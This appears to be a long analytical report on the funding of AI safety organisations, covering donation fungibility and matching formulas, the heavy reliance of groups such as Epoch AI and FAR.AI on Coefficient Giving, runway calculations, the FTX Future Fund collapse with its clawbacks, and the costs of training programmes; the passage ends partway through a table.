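An organisation that relies on public fundraising may not know its budget until the last day of the year. MIRI received 71% of its 2025 donations on or after Christmas Day and almost a third on 31 December. It took until April to sort out cheques, employers' matches and donor-advised funds. MIRI had hoped to raise $6 million but raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, so it expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the fundraiser's 350 donors had given themselves.

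Small donors also need public information. A foundation's staff can read confidential plans, but a person deciding where to send $500 usually relies on what the organisation publishes. In 2019, several supporters told MIRI that they lacked the information to compare it with other charities. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists this among the explanations for that year's result, along with changes to American tax law and fewer good matching offers. Longview's ECF supported only projects with a case that a wide range of donors could follow, and Longview kept confidential and riskier projects for its private funds.

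A fund's main cost is staff time, which is why Longview gave up on the ECF. Manifund needs only about two full-time staff, partly because its donors and regrantors choose what to fund. Even so, its fees were one reason PauseAI US closed its Manifund page and moved its fundraising to cheaper platforms once it had its own charitable status.

These costs are easiest to justify for small organisations. The $100,000 that PauseAI US raised from the public covered more than a third of its spending for the year. By comparison, Coefficient expects to spend an average of more than $200,000 a day on AI safety in 2026.

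## What a dollar from a second funder changes

A $1 million gift to a charity may raise its budget by less than $1 million. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for all of Epoch AI's work anyway, a $1 million gift from another donor leaves Epoch's budget unchanged and gives Coefficient $1 million to spend elsewhere. The donor wanted to fund data on AI models, but the gift in effect pays for whatever Coefficient funds next. Grantmakers call this fungibility, the degree to which one donor's gift replaces money that another would have given.

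A gift can attract money from other donors as well as displace it. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares these two effects to a wedding list. Once one guest has bought the toaster, nobody else will, but if guests have bought half the cutlery, others may want to complete the set.

### What a displaced gift is worth

The value of each dollar given is:

(1 − d) × v + d × b

Here v is the good a dollar does at the group the donor chose, b is the good it would do in the large funder's next-best use, and d is displacement, the fraction of the gift that the large funder would otherwise have supplied. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a group where each dollar does 3 units of good, compared with 1 unit in the large funder's next-best use.

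| Displacement | Extra money for the group | Money freed for the large funder | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 | 3 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | 2 |
| 100% | $0 | $100,000 | 1 |

Even a fully displaced gift does some good, as long as the large funder spends the freed money on something useful. If its next-best grant is almost as good as the one the donor chose, displacement reduces the gift's value only slightly.

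GiveWell makes this kind of estimate for malaria medicine. It thinks there is a 20% chance that one of two big malaria funders would pay for a programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell didn't, and a 65% chance in Togo. It estimates that the Global Fund's alternative spending is worth about 14% as much as the malaria programme. With v set at 1, a dollar is worth about 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo, ignoring any other differences between the two places. A GiveWell researcher agreed, in reply to a reader, that the probabilities were subjective guesses. GiveWell has occasionally checked them by seeing whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. AI safety funders could do the same with their rejected applicants.

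Flynn-Do's *Giving Multipliers* (2022), written for Founders Pledge, describes an extreme case in which all funders agree about every project and share all their information, so they behave like one funder with one budget. An outside gift to a project they were going to support would then be worth exactly as much as a gift to the best project they hadn't yet funded. Flynn-Do admits that real funders disagree and can't all see the same opportunities, so a project needs to appeal to only one of them. A gift to a group that Good Ventures has decided not to fund displaces almost none of Good Ventures' money.

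The value of the freed money also depends on when the large funder spends it. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will* considers a large funder that plans to spend its capital in equal yearly amounts over 20 years. If AGI (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) arrives in five years, the funder will have spent only a quarter of its capital. If money is useless for safety after that, b in the example falls from 1 to 0.25, and a fully displaced gift is worth a quarter as much.

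Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers has a similar effect, because money that its staff have no time to grant goes unspent. A donor who investigates a group and takes over all of its funding frees some of Coefficient's staff time as well as its money, but a donor who asks Coefficient for recommendations takes up some of that time.

### When a limit on one funder works like a match

Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If an organisation caps one funder's share of its budget at s, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept up to s/(1 − s) dollars from that funder. That is $1 at a cap of 50%, $2 at two-thirds and $4 at 80%.

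The match is real only while the limit is what holds the large funder back. Take an organisation that can use $1 million well, has a limit of 50%, and has a large funder willing to fill any gap the limit allows:

| From other donors | From the large funder | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

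Up to $500,000, each outside dollar brings in another from the large funder. After that, each outside dollar replaces one the large funder would have given. A donor therefore needs to know how much the group could use and how much it has already raised. An outside dollar also brings in nothing extra if the large funder would waive its limit rather than let a good group shrink, or if another donor would have given the same dollar anyway.

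Todd wrote in 2024 that groups Good Ventures supports often get 80% of their money from it. That share is what Good Ventures happened to provide and not necessarily a limit, so it doesn't follow that another donor's dollar brings in $4 from Good Ventures. GiveWell (2011) was suspicious of such high ratios because a funder already paying for most of a project may well be willing to pay for all of it.

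The large funder could have spent the matching money on something else, so the value of that alternative must be subtracted. If each outside dollar brings m matching dollars to the same group, it is worth v + m × (v − b). In the example above, a one-to-one match raises the value of an outside dollar from 3 to 5. If the group is no better than the large funder's next-best grant, the match adds nothing.

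GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) makes the same point with a hypothetical example. A charity buys $5,000 worth of pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so the charity should count only 750. Fundraisers who advertise a doubled donation usually count the whole result, including what the second funder's money would have achieved anyway.

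### Formal matching pledges

Some funders explicitly offer to match donations from others. Coefficient has occasionally offered one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a standing programme. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lets applicants choose a rate between $0.25 and $4 of SFF money for each outside dollar. They also specify how much they want as an ordinary grant, how much they hope to raise and a deadline.

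In SFF's example, the invented Beta Institute asks for $35,000 as an ordinary grant and a match of $2 for every $1 donated, on up to $50,000 of donations. If the round awards $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge for the other $65,000, which it must raise $32,500 in donations to collect in full. If the round awards only $20,000, the institute gets all of it unconditionally.

Applicants who accept a match get more weight in the S-process. The software calculates what each group would receive without matching and how much the evaluators value that money. It then adds the value of the outside money that the pledge is expected to attract. Suppose the evaluators value a group's first $100,000 at 10 and its second at 6. If a $100,000 pledge is expected to attract another $100,000, the total value is 16 instead of 10, so the software multiplies the evaluators' curves for that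 group by 1.6 and runs the allocation again.

That calculation can overstate what the pledge achieves. SFF counts donations promised before it announced the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and donations from people who have never heard of the match. A group with a loyal $100,000 donor could collect its whole pledge without raising anything new, unless it chose to exclude that donor from the match. SFF does exclude money from its own funders, whether given directly or through another organisation.

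The evaluators may not understand the system either. *SFF is very suboptimal* says that SFF explained the details of matching only at the end of the 2026 process, and that several evaluators probably left the settings at their defaults. It also says that evaluators paid too little attention to whether they were displacing Good Ventures' funding. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible funders to skip the groups it fully supports.

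An outside donor needs to know instead whether the pledge would have gone unclaimed without their gift. Modeling Cooperation, a small team that builds software for AI governance research, advertised an SFF match on CEA's forum. SFF would match donations one-to-one up to $26,000, but only if the team raised at least $10,000. A $1,000 gift that took the team from $9,000 to $10,000 would release $10,000 from SFF, while the same gift after the team had raised $26,000 would release nothing.

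Popular appeals often claim the full match with or without a particular donor's gift. Donors had used up Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match for the Long-Term Future Fund by 21 December 2023, and EA Funds (2023) said that further gifts would go unmatched. In December 2025, MIRI's donors gave about $200,000 more than they needed to claim SFF's full $1.6 million. In hindsight, any one of them who gave less than $200,000 could have given nothing without reducing the matching money MIRI received.

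Matches between large donors are easier to believe because each donor can see what the others are doing and a single cheque can decide the outcome. Tallinn has offered at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's safety precautions. According to Manifund, he will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If they put in $10 million, the prize will reach its $20 million maximum.

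### Does other donors' money go further?

In October 2025 Coefficient said it could typically offer outside donors grants that it believed were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the least valuable ones that Good Ventures still funds. Coefficient gave four reasons but no calculation, and some of the reasons are stronger than others.

The strongest reason for a second funder to give is that some excellent groups fall outside what Good Ventures will fund. Another reason, nearly as strong, is that some groups, especially in policy, need money from particular kinds of donor to be credible. Good Ventures can't solve either problem by giving more.

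Coefficient also argued that new funders would correct its blind spots. They can do that only if they make their own decisions, but the 2–5 figure is for grants that Coefficient itself recommends. Coefficient's remaining reason was that AI safety as a whole has too little money. That is a reason to give, but it also applies to Good Ventures' marginal dollar, so it can't explain why someone else's dollar should do several times more good.

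Todd based his earlier estimate on applications he evaluated for SFF in 2024. He guessed that groups Good Ventures had stopped funding, or had never fully funded, could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. By that estimate, SFF was turning down work at those groups that would have met Good Ventures' bar if Good Ventures had been willing to consider it.

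This is one evaluator's judgement from one round, although the round's results give it some support. SFF had planned to distribute $5–15 million, gave over $19 million, and still left gaps that Todd thought worth filling. SFF published a list of who would have received the next $5 million or $10 million, but Todd warned that the evaluators had put less effort into that part.

The two estimates are surprisingly consistent. If a group is 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, and each outside dollar also brings in a dollar from Good Ventures that the group would not otherwise have received, the formula gives a value of 2 to 5. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Good Ventures refused to fund many of Todd's groups, so a gift to them would not bring in any of its money.

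### The estimates after the growth of 2026

Much more money has arrived since either estimate was made. When a funder's budget grows, it normally starts making less valuable grants too. This is easy to see in global health, where funders publish their thresholds for grants as numbers. Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell in July 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that during the year GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and Coefficient halved its own threshold.

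If Good Ventures' AI grants have followed the same pattern, its marginal dollar does less good than in 2025, which by itself would increase outside donors' relative advantage. But the other funders' giving is growing faster. In Manifund's figures, Coefficient's giving grows by a factor of about 2.4 from 2025 to 2026, and everyone else's by about 5.4. If doubling the money in either group halves the value of its next dollar, outside donors' advantage of 2–5 times would shrink to about 0.9–2.2 times. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, which may support quite different work, gives about 1.3–3.2 times.

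These numbers are rough. They depend on forecasts and on the assumption that the supply of good projects hasn't grown, and they don't account for how much of the other funders' money goes to groups that Coefficient also supports. Still, the direction is probably right, because several of the gaps Todd described have narrowed. One was funding for think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and Astralis now funds such work in Europe and Asia. Good Ventures has reopened some of the areas it had left. Moskovitz paid for almost half of SFF's 2026 round, so a gift to a group that SFF supports may now displace his money. Todd expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years.

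The implicit match also looks weaker. For Coefficient to provide no more than half of Epoch AI's budget, Epoch would need $68 million from other donors alongside its latest renewal. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder. It is evidently willing to fund a group entirely if it likes the group enough, and then another donor's dollar doesn't release any of Coefficient's money.

Coefficient didn't repeat the 2–5 figure in its September 2026 account of its growth. The figure may still hold for groups that Good Ventures won't fund or that need a particular kind of donor, but it is hard to defend as typical for outside donors at the end of 2026.

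### What one large funder does well

A second funder also has drawbacks. Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* points out that they can see private information about how those grants turned out. A newcomer who sees a polished application may not know that the founder's last project collapsed. The newcomer will also get a disproportionate number of applicants whom better-informed funders have already refused, a problem known as adverse selection. Each extra funder gives harmful projects, as well as neglected ones, another chance at funding.

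Raising money from a large funder also costs little. An organisation that gets a three-year grant can spend those years on its work instead of on public appeals. A single funder can decide quickly, without waiting for partners to agree.

Size matters most for very large projects. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026. Fifty equal donors would have to form a coalition to match any one of them, and a founder might not leave a good job before the donors agreed. These are strong arguments for having at least one big, expert grantmaker, but much weaker arguments for having only one, because a second funder with $200 million a year could also have experienced staff and make big bets.

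### Blind spots, deference and silence

When one funder supplies most of the money, its delays slow the whole field. The best-documented harm from this concentration is Coefficient's delay in expanding its funding for technical safety research. Coefficient later said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for such work.

An independent funder can also find people early. Four of Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* uses this story to raise money, so the example was chosen because it succeeded. Geoffrey Irving was also a large part of why Resolution got the grant. Still, Coefficient ended up backing people whom Manifund's regrantors had funded first.

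Mistakes can last a long time in this field. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that funders get little feedback about whether their strategy works, because some of the dangers they hope to prevent may appear only in the future. They also discuss the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and trace this sameness partly to the ideas of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which wrote most of the influential early articles. The field therefore had a shared way of thinking before Good Ventures became its main source of money, and more donors from the same circles wouldn't necessarily change it.

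*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies how those ideas spread, using an ethnography of the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on it to warn that a close-knit community which relies heavily on trust and reputation can become insular, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Observing a community can show that its members read and trust the same people, but it can't easily show how much of that comes from sharing a funder.

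Research with human participants is a more specific example of a possible blind spot. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that institutions decide which kinds of research look legitimate, and that this kind has trouble spreading when the field's best-known figures don't practise or value it. Such studies also cost more, so a funder that compares proposals mainly by price will tend to pass over them.

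*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of funding and publications, found that money and scientific attention rarely coincide, which is evidence that funders don't simply steer research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That sum looks too small, since Coefficient alone spent $157 million on technical research in 2025, and AI companies pay for much interpretability work themselves. The analysis also found that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If so, researchers have more alternatives than the philanthropic figures suggest, though a campaign group or a small think tank may not be able to use them.

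Self-censorship is harder to study, because people who keep quiet for fear of losing money rarely say so. Most of the evidence is individual testimony, such as Habryka's account of Open Philanthropy's staff, which Moskovitz partly accepted. In the discussion of *SFF is very suboptimal*, another evaluator wrote that SFF had suggested waiting until September to write about their biggest concern, and that they would wait. A commenter wondered whether the whole criticism should have been sent privately, given the harm to SFF's reputation. But the critic published it while the round was still open, and others agreed in public. Evaluators usually have less to lose than applicants, so their frankness is weak evidence of how freely grantees speak.

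New funders will reduce these problems only if they judge groups for themselves. Coefficient was advising dozens of other AI safety funders in 2026, some with billions to give. A group that Coefficient's staff have misjudged gains nothing from those funders if they all follow Coefficient's advice.

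## How organisations depend on a funder, and what happens when it leaves

When an organisation loses its main funder, it has until its savings run out to find another. How long the savings last depends mostly on what share of its income the funder provided. Few AI safety organisations publish enough to calculate this share, but it is above 90% for several of the best-known groups.

### How much comes from one funder

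Epoch AI is unusually open about its funding. Its *Funders* page lists the gifts of $70,000 or more that it has received since June 2022. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in gifts whose amounts Epoch states. The other donors gave $2.2 million in total, including $646,000 from SFF and $600,000 directly from Jaan Tallinn. Epoch's effective number of funders is therefore about 1.1.

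The largest gift on the list is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million renewal that Coefficient announced in September, so it is probably the first year's payment. If so, about $45 million is still to come, which would bring Coefficient's share of the listed gifts to about 98% unless other donors give more.

Epoch also earns money from contracts with organisations such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union's AI Office. It doesn't publish what they pay, but it says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Even if contracts had brought in as much as grants and donations, Coefficient would have provided 48% of Epoch's income.

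FAR.AI, a Berkeley research group that also runs workshops and a shared office, presents its funding as diversified, but most of its 2025 total appears to have come from Coefficient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters for that year: Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. A single Coefficient grant from September 2025 was worth $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies Coefficient's grant database. That grant made up about 95% of the year's total if the total was only slightly over $30 million, and 82% if it was $35 million. Coefficient had also made FAR.AI another grant in April.

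CSET has itself received about $100 million from Open Philanthropy, so some of the remaining money may also have come from Good Ventures. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant also pays for the awards that FAR.AI makes to other researchers. FAR.AI argues that diversified funding will help it withstand changes in the funding environment, but on these figures its four smaller supporters could not come close to replacing Coefficient's money.

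Redwood Research's latest award from Coefficient averages more than $35 million a year. Redwood would need nearly $9 million a year from other sources to keep Coefficient's share of its income to 80% or less. That is about sixteen grants of the average size SFF recommended in 2026.

| Organisation | Largest source | Share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | 100% | All its funding so far |
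| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | 96% | Listed gifts since 2022, without contracts |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | about 95% | 2025 commitments, if they were just over $30 million |
| MIRI | Dustin Moskovitz | 61% | The 2025 fundraiser and the two large gifts that followed |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | about 40% | Income in 2022 |

These five groups are not representative, because groups with very large grants attract more attention. A group's funding can also change quickly, as MIRI's did when Moskovitz's gift arrived only a few months after its public fundraiser.

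### How long the savings last

Suppose an organisation spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month. Its income just covers its costs, and it has $1 million in savings. If it loses a funder that provides 80% of its income, it is short by $200,000 a month, and its savings last five months. If the funder provides 40%, the shortfall is $100,000 a month, and the savings last ten months.

In general, the number of months is the savings divided by the monthly income lost. The table shows the effect of changing one or two conditions at a time if nobody replaces the missing money.

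| Situation | Funder gave 80% | Funder gave 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million in savings, no warning | 5 months | 10 months |
| $2 million in savings | 10 months | 20 months |
| $1 million in savings, but $400,000 restricted to particular projects | 3 months | 6 months |
| Six months' notice | 11 months | 16 months |
| Six months' notice, and the organisation cuts its costs by a fifth at once | about 15 months | 32 months |
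| Eighteen months left on a multi-year grant | 23 months | 28 months |
| No warning, and the organisation must return $500,000 | 2.5 months | 5 months |

Each month of notice adds a month to the runway because the funder keeps paying in the meantime. Cutting costs by $50,000 a month during that period lets the organisation save money while it still has its full income, and reduces its later monthly shortfall by the same amount. For an organisation that gets 80% of its income from one funder, a multi-year grant gives the most protection of the options in the table, but only if the funder still has the money and keeps its promise.

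Five months is little time to replace a funder. A routine Coefficient grant has usually taken two to four months, so the organisation could make one serious attempt. SFF's main round can take much longer. If SFF kept the same timetable, a group whose funder left in May 2026, just after the deadline, would wait until about September 2027 for a decision. One of SFF's faster Speculation Grants might cover part of the gap.

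Growth makes the problem worse if savings don't grow too. Suppose the 80% funder pays for the organisation to triple its spending to $9 million a year, while its savings and other income stay the same. The funder's share rises to 93%, and if it then leaves, the savings last about six weeks. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and in January 2026 FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, though their reserves may have grown as well.

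Having two funders also helps less if they share a donor. Suppose the organisation gets 40% of its income from Coefficient and 40% from SFF, and Moskovitz stops giving. If all of Coefficient's grant was his money, and so was 46% of SFF's (his share of SFF's 2026 main round), the organisation loses 58% of its income and its $1 million lasts just under seven months.

Some organisations publish their runway. Forethought, a research group, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget. It asked for $3.9 million to pay for expansion and keep going until June 2027. Runway depends on an organisation's plans, since hiring more people would use up the same savings sooner.

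Savings can lose value too. Epoch holds shares in semiconductor and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when its work matters most. But a crash in AI shares could shrink Epoch's reserve just as its donors become poorer.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The calculations above mostly assume that an organisation can keep the money it has already received, but in November 2022 many charities learned that they might not be able to keep theirs.

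Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, as Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). By September it had awarded $160 million, roughly $30 million of it for AI safety. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in all of 2023.

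Bankman-Fried turned out to have stolen about $8 billion from FTX's customers. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff announced their resignation the same day. They warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Recipients got no notice, and unpaid instalments of multi-year grants became almost worthless.

A related foundation, run by Bankman-Fried's family, had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemics. ProPublica had received $1.6 million and expected the rest in April 2023 and April 2024. In December 2022 it ended the relationship and announced that it would return the first payment (ProPublica, 2022). Our World in Data, a research publisher, avoided the problem because its trustees had turned down the fund's offer of $7.5 million after checking the donor.

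American bankruptcy law lets a failed company demand back payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. For FTX, that meant payments since mid-August 2022. In early February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. The request didn't mention the Future Fund directly, and none of the fund's grantees had yet received a formal demand. But FTX's managers had two years to file claims, so grantees could not safely assume they could keep the money just because they had not received a demand.

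In practice, recipients also returned much older payments. Stanford University received about $5.5 million between November 2021 and May 2022, all outside the 90-day period. Fortune (2023) reported that the university agreed to return the full amount.

| Recipient | Received from FTX and related foundations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Paid back an equal amount in a settlement |
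| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | FTX's new managers looked into recovering it |
| Stanford University | about $5.5 million | Agreed to return all of it |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | about $4 million | Settled for $1.7 million after FTX sued |
| ProPublica | $1.6 million of a promised $5 million | Returned it |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | Set it aside, then returned it minus costs |

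The figure for the Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on AI risk, comes from Nover, in *Hard Numbers*.

Repaying a grant did more harm to organisations that had already spent the money. ARC, a technical research group, still had most of its FTX grant and had supporters who were happy to replace it. ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required (*Funding from FTX*, 2022). It called its decision "particularly straightforward" and recognised that the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and might struggle to raise more.

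Effective Ventures was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. It paid part of its settlement with money from donors other than FTX, who agreed to this use. The settlement spared many people who had received small grants of FTX money through Effective Ventures, because suing them would have cost more than it was worth. Effective Ventures hired a law firm, Mintz, which found no evidence that its staff or trustees had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures then planned to turn its projects into separate legal bodies over one to two years.

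Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had spent almost all of its FTX grants when FTX collapsed. It offered FTX a large part of its remaining cash and assets, but FTX refused and sued. Legal fees came to about another 15% of what FTX had given, and the case took up Oliver Habryka's energy for most of a year.

Tallinn helped Lightcone pay the $1.7 million settlement, as did Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises SFF's rounds. In return, Lightcone receives only half of each SFF award until the withheld halves total $1.29 million. This still affected its fundraising in late 2025, three years after the collapse, when SFF matched donations to Lightcone at 12.5%, half the rate Lightcone had applied for.

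FTX's customers recovered far more than most people had expected. By January 2024 FTX expected to repay them in full. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, recovering old payments had become less urgent because cryptocurrencies and FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic had risen in value. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* reports that FTX has since returned more than $5 billion and promised most customers more than they lost in dollar terms. ARC had warned that it might change its mind about returning its FTX grant if customers got all their money back, but it had returned the grant by the end of 2024.

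### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but it had less money available than a year earlier because Meta's share price had fallen, along with much of the market. The field's two largest sources of money therefore shrank in the same year. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and effective altruism, expecting to resume after about a month. It honoured its existing grants but planned to fund a smaller proportion of the projects it considered, because the Future Fund's former grantees would be competing for the same money.

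Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had never received their promised grants, and from those who wanted to set FTX money aside to return it. It later gave individuals $753,162 to help with career transitions. It recorded its support for organisations separately, so its total support was larger. It did not promise to replace every lost grant, which was reasonable because it might have rejected some of those projects itself.

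Other donors covered part of the gap. SFF distributed about $18 million in 2022 and expected to give $30–42 million in 2023. Habryka's team started Lightspeed Grants, with Tallinn as its main funder, and about 600 applicants competed for a planned $5 million. Manifund started its regranting programme the same year. Alignment grantmakers had long complained that they had more money than good projects, but by July 2023 they were reportedly short of money instead. The field was also growing, so the collapse can't explain all of the new demand for grants.

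Lightcone had three main funders in 2022: Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and SFF. The Future Fund collapsed because of fraud. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants, then changed what it would support and stopped funding Lightcone. SFF remained, with half of its awards held back. Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, two cryptocurrency founders, each gave $1 million in 2023 to keep it going.

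Even so, Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank in late 2024 and needed around $3 million for the next twelve months. At an even rate of spending, its balance would have lasted less than a month. It survived because donors gave about $3.1 million over the following year, almost exactly what it spent.

Having three funders did not prevent the crisis, but without SFF and the individual donors, Lightcone would probably have closed.

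### Would more sources of income help?

Researchers have studied for decades whether diversifying income improves a nonprofit's finances, mostly in ordinary charities. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined the results in a 2019 meta-analysis and summarised them for managers in Nonprofit Quarterly. They found that diversifying sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes, including growth, volatility, profit margins and survival.

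The arguments for and against having several sources of income are easier to apply than the averages. A charity with several funders keeps some income when one leaves, so it has more options than a charity that loses everything. It also has more freedom because no single funder controls its budget, and dealing with several kinds of supporters makes it better known. But each source requires its own skills and staff time, and income from one source can reduce income from another. Hung and Hager give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book that earns the museum $15 and then feels no need to donate $150.

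This last problem may be greater in AI safety, where many donors look for groups that other funders won't support. Someone who reads about Epoch's $68 million renewal has a good reason to give elsewhere. A very large grant can therefore make it harder for the recipient to reduce its dependence on the funder.

Studies of how much nonprofits' income fluctuates give some support to diversification. Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* examined nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and found that those with more varied income had steadier revenue in normal conditions. A study described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review found that charities relying mainly on donations had more volatile finances over time. The researchers recommended adding grants, investments or earned income, but also found that an organisation's size mattered more than its mix of income.

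Investment theory suggests that diversifying makes a charity's income steadier but lowers its expected income, because the charity relies less on its most rewarding source. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested this on nonprofits and concluded that the trade-off can't be taken for granted, so a charity can't assume that new sources will slow its growth or make its income steadier.

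Organisations have goals other than stability. An article in Nonprofit Quarterly gives the example of the New-York Historical Society, which has survived since 1804. The Metropolitan Museum of Art and the New York Public Library are both much younger, but together they spend thirty times as much. An AI safety group that expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within a few years might sensibly accept a higher risk of closing in exchange for faster growth.

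This research applies only partly to AI safety. Much of it measures how varied an organisation's income is by type, such as donations, government grants, investments and sales. A research group funded by ten independent foundations might score the same as one funded by a single foundation, because all of the money counts as donations. For Resolution or FAR.AI, the difference between one funder and ten matters most.

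Measures of volatility count increases as well as falls. The gifts that Epoch lists from Coefficient rose from $4.1 million in 2024 to $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026. That income is very unstable by the usual measure, but rapid growth is a different problem from losing a funder.

The benefit of adding funders also depends on whether they are likely to leave at the same time. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. An organisation with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. With two equal and independent funders, that chance falls to 1%, but the organisation has an 18% chance of losing half its funding. If the two funders depend on the same fortune or follow the same adviser, the chance of losing both rises towards 10%.

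For a small organisation, savings may be cheaper protection than more funders. In the earlier example, cutting the main funder's share from 80% to 40% means raising an extra $1.2 million from other donors every year. Saving another $1 million once gives the same ten months of runway. A funder giving general support could allow for such a reserve. But the reserve would not make the organisation any freer to disagree with that funder, and for a group that judges AI companies or advises governments, that freedom may be the better reason to look for other funders.

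## How training and community organisations stay solvent

Field-building groups find it especially hard to build savings or replace a lost funder. Most of the people they serve are students or career changers, who can't pay much. The benefits usually come later, when former trainees do good work for other organisations. Each new cohort also needs stipends, rooms and staff.

### What a participant costs

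MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, offered each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. With about 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone would cost $3.2 million.

The winter 2027 terms are more generous. MATS offers $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. Over 12 weeks, that comes to about $62,000 for a technical fellow who uses the whole allowance. About 75% of fellows continue into MATS's extension, which pays for another 6 to 12 months of research, so MATS is still paying for one cohort when the next arrives.

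Apart Research finds newcomers through online weekend hackathons and helps the best of them turn their projects into papers. In November 2025 it estimated that a hackathon with at least 300 people would cost $12,500, or about $42 per person. A place in its Studio, where people develop a research proposal over four to six weeks, cost about $1,000, and a place in its longer fellowship about $5,000. Participants work remotely, often alongside a job.

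Such figures can make a programme look cheaper than it is. Earlier in 2025, Apart Research told donors that $100,000 would pay for four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. But it planned 10 to 15 papers on a yearly budget of $954,800, which works out at $64,000 to $95,000 each. The true cost per paper is somewhere between these two estimates, because the budget also paid for hackathons.

The finances of other programmes are harder to compare. ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills used in alignment research, takes about 30 people per cohort. AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, operates on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. These figures come from *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes, only one of which publishes its full cost per outcome.

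| Organisation | Money | People | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | $50 million for two years | 12 staff, 18 planned by the end of 2026 | no figure |
| BlueDot Impact | $71 million raised in all | 20 staff, about 50 planned | no figure |
| MATS | no total | about 120 fellows per cohort | $27,000 in summer 2026, before housing, travel and staff |
| Apart Research | $954,800 sought in 2025 | about 4 staff in late 2025 | $42 to $5,000, depending on the programme |
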